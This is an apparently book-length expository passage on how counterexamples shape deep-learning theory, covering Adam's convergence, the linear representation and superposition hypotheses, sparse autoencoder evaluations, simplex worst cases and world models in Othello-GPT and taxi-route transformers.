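### Adam and the order of choices

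Two theorems about the same method can seem to contradict each other when they differ only in the order of their quantifiers. The best-known case in deep learning concerns Adam, the training rule behind most large language models. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its slopes. For a single weight x with slope gₜ at step t, it keeps two running averages,

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ and vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²,

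and subtracts αₜmₜ/√vₜ from x, where αₜ is the step size. The settings β₁ and β₂ lie between 0 and 1 and determine how far back the averages reach.

Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam and published a proof that it converges on convex problems. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) refuted this with a problem in which x must stay between −1 and 1. The loss is Cx on every third step and −x on the other two, with C greater than 2. Over three steps the losses add up to (C − 2)x, so the best choice is x = −1.

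With C = 3, β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1, Adam moves x in the wrong direction. Once the averages have settled into a cycle, the slope of 3 moves x left by 1.05 times the step size, and the two slopes of −1 move it right by 0.76 and 0.97 times the step size. Each cycle therefore moves x right by 0.68 times the step size, and x ends up at +1, the worst possible point. This happens because dividing by √vₜ shrinks the one large slope to almost the same size as the others.

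Reddi and colleagues also proved that for any fixed settings with β₁ < √β₂ there is a problem on which Adam fails. Most people use settings in this range. GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 were all trained successfully with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, explained why there is no contradiction. Reddi and colleagues chose the settings first and then built a problem to defeat them, whereas practitioners have a problem first and then choose the settings. In symbols, with s for the settings and P for the problem, the two theorems have the forms

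- for every s there is a P on which Adam with s fails
- for every P there is an s with which Adam succeeds on P.

Zhang and colleagues proved a result of the second form. For a class of problems with a fixed number of batches and fixed limits on how irregular the slopes can be, there is a threshold for β₂ above which Adam approaches points where the slope is zero, provided β₁ < √β₂. If those points differ between batches, Adam reaches only their neighbourhood.

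The three-step problem shows how both forms can hold. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) gives formulas for the settled averages, which let us calculate the net movement per cycle. The table shows the movement towards the correct answer as a multiple of the step size, for β₁ = 0. A negative number means that Adam moves away from the correct answer.

| Large slope C | β₂ = 0.1 | β₂ = 0.9 | β₂ = 0.99 | β₂ = 0.999 |
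|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.68 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 2.05 | −0.83 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2.005 | −0.83 | −0.05 | −0.002 | 0.003 |

Every row has a setting that works, because Adam succeeds for any given C if β₂ is large enough. But no single β₂ works for every C. For β₂ close to 1, Adam fails on these problems when C − 2 is less than about ¾(1 − β₂), so with β₂ = 0.999 it fails at C = 2.0005.

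Heilman and Mohanty used this family to strengthen the counterexample. Reddi and colleagues needed larger and larger slopes as the settings approached 1, and their theorem did not cover β₁ ≥ √β₂. The new proof covers all fixed β₁ and β₂ below 1 with slopes no larger than 3, and the failure persists when the slopes come in random order. But the harm can be slight. When x is stuck at +1, the average loss exceeds the best possible by 2(C − 2)/3 per step. For β₁ = 0 and β₂ near 1, the excess in this family is at most about (1 − β₂)/2, or 0.0005 for β₂ = 0.999.

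Reddi and colleagues had already observed that users would need settings suited to each problem, but feared that every weight would need its own. The convergence theorem needs only one pair. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, add that the threshold for β₂ rises with the number of batches, so training with small batches needs a larger β₂. They cite experiments on a language model with 1.2 billion weights, where the best β₂ was 0.999 for a batch size of 64 and 0.95 for 16,384. The counterexample thus identified a setting that matters in practice, but did not show that Adam is unreliable.

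Zhang and colleagues also give a divergence theorem for small β₂ with the problem class fixed in advance. Heilman and Mohanty think that its proof does not address every setting it is meant to cover, but that the gaps can be repaired. The convergence theorem does not depend on this proof.

Similarly, in the theory of superposition, Shi and colleagues note that bounds on the necessary width of a layer often seem to conflict because they assume different decoders, data or permitted errors. For example, the nearly quadratic width mentioned earlier applies to linear readouts, while a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation needs a width roughly linear in the number of active features.

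### Lakatos on responding to counterexamples

In *Proofs and Refutations*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos studied how mathematicians react to counterexamples. His main example is Euler's formula for polyhedra, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. The formula holds for a cube (8 − 12 + 6 = 2) but fails for a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it (16 − 24 + 12 = 4).

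One response to the counterexample is to declare that a hollow cube is not really a polyhedron. This saves the formula by changing the meaning of "polyhedron", and it can be repeated for every new counterexample. Another is to restrict the claim to a class of solids for which it is true, such as convex polyhedra, but this leaves out many other solids that satisfy the formula.

Lakatos preferred to look in the proof for the hidden assumption that the counterexample violates. Augustin-Louis Cauchy's proof starts by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat. This is impossible for the hollow cube, whose inner surface is separate from its outer one. Making the assumption an explicit condition repairs the theorem and shows why the condition is needed.

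Researchers responded to the Adam counterexample in two of these ways. Reddi and colleagues found that the original proof assumed that the effective learning rate αₜ/√vₜ never increases, but in their example it rises whenever the large slope fades from the average. They repaired the method by replacing vₜ with its largest value so far, which makes the assumption true. With C = 3 and β₂ = 0.1, the repaired method's net movement is 0.35 in the right direction. Zhang and colleagues kept the method unchanged and restricted the claim to suitable settings. According to Heilman and Mohanty, Adam still seems to be more widely used than the repaired version, AMSGrad.

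### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent features as directions in their activations, and its defenders can give all three responses. Elhage and colleagues made the hypothesis popular in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 papers that used the name in 2025, compared with two in 2022. They distinguish a strong form, in which all features that networks use are linear, from a weak form, in which some are.

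In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a counterexample to the strong form. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single vector as memory, to repeat up to nine random tokens from a set of 30. The smallest networks stored the tokens at different scales along shared directions, somewhat like the digits of a number. For example, the number 3.72 can store the tokens 3, 7 and 2. To read the 7, one first has to subtract the 3, so no linear function of the number gives the second digit. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because one has to peel off the layers in order.

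They tested each kind of storage by replacing a token in the memory vector and checking whether the network then produced the altered sequence. The table gives the average success rate over five training runs. For the row on pairs, they looked for linear subspaces that store two neighbouring tokens together.

| Storage assumed | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
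| A linear subspace for each token | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A linear subspace for each pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion layers | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

A search for linear subspaces could fail because the search method is flawed. To check this, Csordás and colleagues applied the method to equally small networks that did not receive their own previous outputs as input, and it succeeded. In the larger networks, both linear and onion replacements work, so the onion method's success does not by itself show that a network lacks linear storage.

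*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to calculate with days and months. A circle needs two dimensions, so this refutes the claim that every feature is a single direction. But some researchers, including Chris Olah, consider the one-dimensional part of the hypothesis less important. Each circle still lies in its own plane, whereas the layers of an onion have no separate linear subspaces. The onion networks are therefore the stronger counterexample, although they are much less like language models.

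Someone could exclude both cases by saying that only directions count as features. Lee and colleagues criticize this move because no observation could then count against the hypothesis. Redefining a feature is legitimate if the new definition can fail a test. Researchers studying a network trained on the board game Othello replaced one testable claim with another. Linear readouts identified pieces as black or white with only 62–75% accuracy, but they identified whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent with 99% accuracy.

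The weak form claims too little, because a single linear feature proves it, however many nonlinear ones exist. So it gives no assurance that a linear tool will work on the next feature, although many papers cite the hypothesis to justify such tools. Lee and colleagues propose restricting each claim to a named model, a location in that model, a feature and a dataset, with a stated tolerance for error. They also separate the claim that a feature can be read linearly from the claim that the network uses it in that form.

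To repair the claim, researchers would have to specify which condition makes representations linear. The onion results suggest that the network must be large enough, since separate subspaces for single tokens appeared only as the networks grew. Lee and colleagues describe another possible condition, frequency in the training data, based on work by Jack Merullo and colleagues. That work found linear relations for pairs that often occur together in the data, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. So far this is a correlation, but if either condition holds up, researchers could use it to predict whether features that nobody has examined yet are linear.

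### When the measurement is in dispute

Researchers may also disagree about whether a counterexample has the property it is supposed to have. This happened with the information-bottleneck account of deep learning, which Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby tested on small networks in 2017. They reported that training has two phases, in which the network first fits the labels and then slowly compresses its input, so that its hidden-layer activations carry less information about the input. They argued that this compression explains why networks generalize.

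Andrew Saxe and colleagues replied in 2018 with networks that generalized without compressing. They attributed the original result to the tanh activation function, which flattens out near −1 and 1. Networks with ReLU units generally showed no compression phase.

The dispute depended on how to measure information. Take one tanh unit with a nonzero weight w, whose input is −1, −½, ½ or 1 with equal probability. Its four outputs are always different, so they carry 2 bits of information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 bins and treated outputs in the same bin as equal. With w = 1, the outputs are about ±0.46 and ±0.76, which fall into four bins, so the measured information is 2 bits. With w = 10, the outputs are all within 0.0001 of −1 or 1 and fall into two bins, so the measured information is only 1 bit.

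A ReLU unit with the same inputs outputs 0, 0, w/2 and w. With bins of the same width, it carries 1.5 bits at both weights, so it shows no compression. Tishby objected that Saxe and colleagues had measured ReLU networks badly. Later studies that fitted the bins to the activations found compression in some ReLU networks. Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues then argued that these measurements reflect how tightly the activations cluster, because the true information in a network without added noise is often constant or infinite.

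Another counterexample avoided the problem of measurement. In 2018 Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues built image classifiers whose layers, up to the last step, can be run backwards to recover the input exactly. Those layers lose no information, whichever estimator one uses, yet the classifiers did about as well on ImageNet as comparable ordinary networks. This refutes the claim that hidden layers must discard information for a network to generalize, but leaves open whether clustering helps ordinary networks.

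### Worst cases in linear programming

Linear programming had a similar gap between worst cases and experience long before deep learning. The task is to maximize a linear quantity under linear constraints, which define a polyhedron. If a best solution exists, one lies at a corner, so the simplex method moves along the edges from corner to corner, improving the quantity as it goes. In 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty constructed squashed cubes on which a standard version of the method visits every corner, which with 50 variables means 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) corners. This refuted the claim that the method is always fast, but people kept using it because it was fast on their problems.

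Smoothed analysis, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced in 2001, explained part of this success. They proved that if a little random noise is added to the numbers in any linear program, even a worst-case one, a version of the simplex method takes a polynomial number of steps on average. Bad cases such as Klee and Minty's are therefore isolated. The explanation is incomplete, since practical problems are not random perturbations of other problems. *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book, or, what theory can learn from practice* (Huiberts, March 2026) still describes the method as much faster than theory can explain, and presents a new analysis with assumptions taken from software manuals.

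In November 2026 OpenAI settled a related question by disproving the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The diameter of a polyhedron is the number of edges needed to get from any corner to any other. Warren Hirsch had conjectured that it is at most n − d for a polyhedron with n faces in d dimensions. Francisco Santos refuted this in 2010 with a polyhedron of diameter 1.05(n − d), but the diameter could still have been bounded by some polynomial in n and d, as the polynomial Hirsch conjecture claims. Kalai (2026), who led an online collaboration on the question in 2010, reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that no polynomial bound holds, even for polytopes with only 2d faces.

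Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the path in the counterexample stays too long even if each step may jump to any corner of the same low-dimensional face. Therefore, no version of the simplex method that visits only exact corners can run in polynomial time on every problem.

Huiberts nevertheless expects little practical effect. According to an AI system that Huiberts consulted, the smallest polytope in the construction has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions. More importantly, real software slightly shifts the constraints as it runs, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that simplex methods that do this run in polynomial time. Together, the two results prove that shifting the constraints makes the method faster in the worst case. OpenAI also found a different algorithm for linear programming that takes a polynomial number of arithmetic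 steps, however many digits the input numbers have. The long paths are therefore a limitation of one way of solving linear programs, which are not that hard in themselves.

### How far a counterexample reaches

Four tests help to show whether a counterexample matters for typical cases. They are unnecessary when the claim covers every case.

The easiest way to test whether a counterexample bears on typical cases is to change it slightly and see whether the failure remains. The saddle in the two-weight linear network matters little because almost any shift of the starting weights avoids it, whereas the XOR network that always outputs ½ stays stuck after small changes. In the Adam example, Adam still fails when the slopes come in random order, but for a given C, raising β₂ far enough removes the failure. The small changes tested should match what varies in practice.

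A second test is whether ordinary training produces the exception. Dinh and colleagues' sharp network did not come from training, whereas the onion networks came from a standard optimizer and loss. The onion networks therefore show that training can produce nonlinear storage, but not that larger networks with other tasks will use it. The results for 512 and 1,024 units suggest that the outcome changes when a network has room for linear storage.

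The exception should also occur with natural data. The onion networks fail this test because their random tokens have none of the regularities of language. The weekday circles come from models trained on ordinary text, but they may use only part of the circle when processing it. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) took 16-token passages from web pages, each ending in a weekday, and replaced that day with each of the other six. The preceding words mostly shifted all seven days together and did not systematically move them into the gaps between days. If the models regularly use only seven places on the circle, a defender of the linear hypothesis could treat each day as a separate feature with its own direction, but would still have to explain the models' use of the circle in arithmetic.

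The last step is to measure how often the exception occurs and how much harm it does. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 2,500 combinations of β₁ and β₂. When both were small, the training loss was about 1.4 times as high as in the good region. In the 2022 experiments, the error on a simple convex function built to expose the problem had been 70 times as high. The failure therefore also occurs on real images, but it is much milder there and occurs at settings that few people would choose. Finding out how often it affects language models would require sampling the settings and batch sizes that people use.

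## Testing whether a possible mechanism is the actual one

A toy model can show that a mechanism is possible, but only evidence from a trained network can show that the mechanism is at work there. Researchers have tried to collect such evidence for superposition, which the toy networks described earlier use to store more features than they have dimensions. Five things help to turn a how-possibly explanation into a how-actually one:

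1. A prediction that rival mechanisms do not share. Even a tiny XOR network has thousands of explanations that fit its activations, so evidence that fits them all is of little use.
2. A measurement of the predicted effect in the trained network.
3. The same measurement on a network with random weights. If the result is the same, it does not reflect anything the network learned.
4. An intervention. Changing the proposed mechanism should change the network's behaviour in the way the explanation predicts.
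5. An estimate of how widely the mechanism holds across layers, models and training data.

Each of these reduces link uncertainty, but they support claims of different strength. Shi and colleagues' September 2026 survey distinguishes six levels of claim about a feature. The table applies these levels to a Golden Gate Bridge feature that researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported in one of its language models.

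| Level | Claim |
|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activations carry some information about whether the text mentions the bridge. |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of readout recovers the feature's value accurately. |
| 3. Identification | The direction that the researchers found is the one along which the network stores the feature. |
| 4. Functional substitution | The network behaves the same if a reconstruction built from features replaces its activations. |
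| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes the network's behaviour by the proposed route. |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation correctly predicts the effects of changes that nobody used in developing it. |

Evidence for one level does not automatically support the others. For example, a readout may recover a feature's value accurately even though the data do not determine the feature's direction. Shi and colleagues count features as superposed only if their directions overlap and a single decoder recovers each within a stated error, so superposition in a trained network is a claim at levels 2 and 3.

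### Why mixed neurons are not enough

Superposition was meant to explain why many neurons respond to several unrelated things, but a rival explanation predicts the same observation. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores two features, with values f₁ and f₂, along perpendicular directions that are turned 45° away from the neurons. The neurons then have the activations

(f₁ − f₂)/√2 and (f₁ + f₂)/√2.

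Both neurons respond to both features. But adding the two activations and dividing by √2 gives exactly f₁, so the features do not interfere, and the layer stores no more features than it has dimensions. Neurons that respond to several features could therefore result from either superposition or a simple rotation.

A rotation cannot add dimensions, however. A layer with m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so if it stores more than m features as directions, some of those directions must overlap. To show that a layer stores this many, researchers need a way to find the features and count them.

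### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct the activations of a larger one. It has a single hidden layer that is much wider than its input. Given an activation vector x, hidden unit i computes

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ),

and the reconstruction x̂ is a constant vector plus the sum of fᵢdᵢ over all hidden units. The vector dᵢ is the autoencoder's estimate of a feature's direction. Researchers call the hidden units latents, to distinguish them from the features they are supposed to match. Training minimizes

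‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second pushes most latents to zero on any given input. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could lower the penalty without zeroing any latents, by making fᵢ small and dᵢ long.

In 2023 Anthropic researchers used this method on a one-layer transformer and found latents that responded to features such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, using autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations.

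Many latents had clear meanings. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text. To check such interpretations, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well a latent's description matched the text that activated it. They also changed a latent's activity, and the model's output changed in ways that fitted the description.

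This intervention is evidence at level 5, but it does not test superposition, since a direction perpendicular to all other features could steer the model just as well. The number of latents does not directly measure the number of features, because researchers choose it before training. About 65% of the latents in the largest autoencoder were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, but that still leaves nearly 12 million live ones. If most of these were features of the model, superposition would be beyond doubt, since layers have only thousands of dimensions. But Templeton and colleagues began by assuming the superposition hypothesis, which makes a sparse autoencoder a natural method. They also acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to tell whether their features captured the model's computations.

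### Good reconstructions from the wrong directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the method on artificial activations with known features. They made each activation by adding up about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones to match the data.

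When all the features were equally common, three of the four kinds explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. One of them found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, the fourth kind found 43% and the other three found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common features. All four explained 71% of the variance in this case.

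This is possible because a large collection of random directions can approximate almost any vector. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest one to a given vector typically accounts for about 12% of its squared length. Subtracting that part and repeating the search 20 times leaves roughly a tenth of the squared length. An autoencoder cannot search this thoroughly, but it can still reconstruct most of the variance without the true features. The experiment is an existence proof. It shows that explaining 65% of the variance is poor evidence that the directions found in Claude 3 Sonnet were right, though it does not show that they were wrong.

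Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on a layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B while preventing parts of them from learning. In one control, the directions dᵢ stayed at random values with the same covariance as real activations. In another, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In a third, they froze the weights wᵢ, which determine what each latent responds to. The table gives the results for one kind of autoencoder. The probing score is the accuracy with which a single latent identifies a concept, such as the language of a text. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering related ones, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan but still have Parisians speak French.

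| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions held near random starts | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Response weights frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The autoencoder whose directions stayed near their random starting values scored 0.88 on a test of how well short descriptions predict when latents are active. The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90.

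These controls weaken the evidence from sparse autoencoders, but less than the closest pairs of scores suggest, because no single control matches full training on every test. Across models, layers and types of autoencoder, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The description test is about when a latent is active, which depends on the response weights, so there is little reason to expect lower scores when only the directions are restricted.

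A cosine of 0.8 also allows more learning than it seems to. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its initial direction and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to that initial direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the reachable cosine to 0.31. The scores then fell only slightly, to 0.64 for probing and 0.68 for editing, so this objection does not answer the criticism of the tests. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

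### Autoencoders on untrained transformers

Another control randomizes the transformer instead of the autoencoder. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations. A language model described each latent, then judged from the description which words activated it. For the larger models, the scores for these judgments overlapped between trained and random transformers.

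The scores dropped to about chance only when every occurrence of a token got a new random vector. In a randomized transformer, the same word always has the same input vector, so a latent can respond to one particular word, which makes the latent easy to describe.

Superposition in the data can also persist through random layers. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where the columns of D are overlapping directions and z is a list of mostly zero feature values. If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix A, the output ADz is again a combination of a few overlapping directions, with the same values z. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible cause of their result. An autoencoder could then find genuine superposition that the network had neither learned nor used.

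Trained and random transformers did differ in one measurement, the range of tokens that each latent responded to. In trained transformers, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in random transformers they mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The description scores also separated trained from random networks better in small models, and the 2023 Anthropic study had found a clear difference with its one-layer transformer. So the control shows that a high average description score is no evidence that autoencoders find anything of interest in trained models, but it does not rule out that they do.

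### Predictions about whole models

Evidence for superposition can also come from its effects on a whole model. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used superposition to explain why the loss of language models falls so regularly as the models grow. Their toy model, whose features occur at different frequencies, is nearly the same as that of Elhage and colleagues. They used a modified form of weight decay to control how much superposition the network learned.

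Without superposition, a network with m dimensions stores the m most common features, and its loss comes from the features it doesn't store. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss is proportional to 1/m^(α − 1). For α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%.

With strong superposition, the network stores every feature, and the loss comes from interference. When feature j is active, it adds an error to output i proportional to the dot product of the directions for features i and j. If many more than m directions are spread evenly through m dimensions, the square of this dot product averages about 1/m. The loss is then proportional to 1/m, so doubling the width m halves the loss. This holds for a wide range of feature frequencies.

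The two cases therefore lead to different predictions, and the difference is large for language, where word frequencies have an α close to 1. Liu, Liu and Gore fitted a constant plus a term proportional to 1/mᵃ to the losses of four families of open language models, which ranged from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They found a = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the value of 1 predicted for strong superposition.

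They also measured the output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and found that the average squared overlap between rows was roughly 1/m. Without a random control, this would be weak evidence, because random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of exactly 1/m, so an untrained matrix would give the same result. Some overlap in this matrix is also unavoidable, because tens of thousands of tokens have to share a few thousand dimensions. The measurement also treats tokens as the features, so it doesn't show whether the intermediate layers store more abstract features this way.

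Other explanations could also account for the matching exponent. Wider language models are usually deeper, and Liu, Liu and Gore did not measure how much of the improvement comes from depth. They mention another toy model that also predicts a loss proportional to 1/m, because many parts of the network do the same job and their errors average out, though it applies mainly to networks that are large for their task. Varying superposition in language models while keeping the width fixed would help to decide between these explanations. The researchers did this in their toy model, and a similar experiment with language models is possible in principle.

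A second prediction distinguishes superposition from rotation. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, consider two networks that store the same n features in m dimensions, but along different overlapping directions. Common similarity measures check whether inputs that get similar responses in one network also get similar responses in the other. If the directions are random and m is much smaller than n, the measured similarity is only about m/n, or 0.1 for 1,000 features in 100 dimensions. Rotating perpendicular features does not lower the measured similarity, because it leaves the similarities between responses unchanged.

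If superposition hides the agreement between two networks, recovering their features should reveal it. In pretrained vision and language models, the latents of sparse autoencoders agreed better between networks than the raw activations did. Liu, Issa and colleagues call this "consistent with superposition in real systems", which is a fair description because the latents may not be the networks' own features.

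### Interference weights

Superposition also predicts that some weights between features serve no purpose and exist only because the features' directions overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. In the toy model, the effective weight from feature j to output i is the dot product Wᵢ · Wⱼ. In the triangle described earlier, each output has a weight of 1 from its own feature and an interference weight of −½ from each of the others.

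Olah and colleagues trained two toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions from different random seeds and compared their effective weights. The useful weights were similar in both networks, while the interference weights were unrelated. The 2023 study of one-layer language models had found a similar pattern in the weights between features and output tokens. Olah and colleagues conclude that interference weights probably occur in real models too, but they ask readers to treat the note like remarks at a lab meeting and to have low confidence in its claims.

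Their caution is reasonable because they stopped training the toy networks early to improve the resemblance, and they needed a more complicated toy model to reproduce another pattern, in which useful and interference weights have similar sizes. A model adjusted until it resembles the target shows that superposition could produce the pattern, but it provides much less evidence that nothing else would.

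If interference weights are common, they make level 6 hard to reach. Even with all the right features, researchers could not read a network's mechanism from the weights between them, because many of those weights would be noise. Olah and colleagues define a useful weight as one whose removal increases the loss, but testing every weight this way is impractical, since two layers with ten million features each have 10¹⁴ weights between them.

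Recent surveys do not treat the matter as settled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey from November, discusses superposition among its core hypotheses, next to the linear representation hypothesis. Shi and colleagues point out that directions that barely move from their random starting values can score highly on several common tests, although they find that recovered features have been useful for detection and intervention in particular settings. There is good evidence that language models contain directions that carry meaning and influence behaviour, but the evidence that these directions are the models' own features, and that there are more of them than the dimensions allow without overlap, is still mostly indirect.

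### A board inside Othello-GPT

A network trained on the board game Othello passed more of the five tests, partly because researchers knew exactly what to look for. Some critics had argued that a system trained only to predict the next word can learn only surface statistics, meaning correlations in its data, and no model of the world that produced the data, but a single counterexample can refute this claim.

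Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each move was a token naming one of 60 squares, and the network was never given a board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The network had not simply memorized games, since its error rate on test games was still only 0.02% when the training data excluded every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

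The search for a representation of the board used probes, small classifiers that take the network's activations as input and predict whether each square is empty, black or white. A probe with one hidden layer misclassified 1.7% of squares at the network's best layer, compared with about 26% on a network with random weights. The result therefore passes the random-weights control, which many tests of sparse autoencoders fail.

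A probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the network uses it, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. They had to repeat the adjustment in later layers, because the network otherwise partly restored the original board. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of wrong or missing moves from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, for which the network could hardly have learned specific correlations, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

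Othello-GPT is therefore a counterexample to the claim that next-token prediction cannot produce a world model. Later work changed the description of the mechanism. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was essentially nonlinear because their linear probes had error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports linear representations in the same network, and linear readouts work well if they label pieces by owner instead of colour. The result is also not limited to one architecture. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

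### Good predictions from an incoherent map

A network can make accurate predictions without having a world model, so the finding from Othello-GPT does not extend to every accurate network. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple counterexample. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, players drop discs until the board is full. A model that gives every column a probability of 1/7, whatever the position, predicts legal moves in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

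Different positions often allow the same next moves, so Vafa and colleagues test longer continuations. In their compression test, they take two sequences that lead to the same position and check whether the model allows the same continuations after both. In their distinction test, they take sequences that lead to different positions and look for the shortest continuations that are legal in one but not in the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model gets right, and precision is the share of the model's predicted differences that are real.

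They applied the tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride consisted of a start, a destination and a series of turns. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with distances altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Location readable from activations | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
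|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The percentages for legal turns are rounded, but all three models were nearly perfect by the usual standard. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route in 97% of new cases. Its low distinction recall is partly expected because it learned to give legal but roundabout turns a low probability. This does not explain its poor compression score, because the best way to continue from an intersection does not depend on how one got there.

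Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional random slips by a model with a correct map do not explain the errors.

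The defects mattered when the models had to handle detours. At each step, there was a 10% chance that the model's chosen turn would be replaced by the legal turn it ranked lowest. Under this test, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 6%, while the random-walk model still produced valid routes every time. When the chance was 75%, the random-walk model produced valid routes about half the time.

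Some language models of the time showed a similar gap. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often judged further clues differently depending on which set it had been given, so its compression precision was only 0.21.

Vafa and colleagues also tested two of Li and colleagues' Othello networks. The network trained on random games did well on both tests and played almost perfectly after forced detours. A network with the same architecture, trained on about 110,000 games from human championships, did badly on both tests and failed as soon as detours began. It had seen far fewer games, and the championship players had avoided many legal moves, so the comparison does not show which difference was responsible. The Manhattan model trained on random walks had also seen many more routes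 than the others. Whether next-token prediction produces a coherent world model therefore depends on the training data as well as the architecture. Ordinary text differs from random legal play in both purpose and coverage of possible situations.
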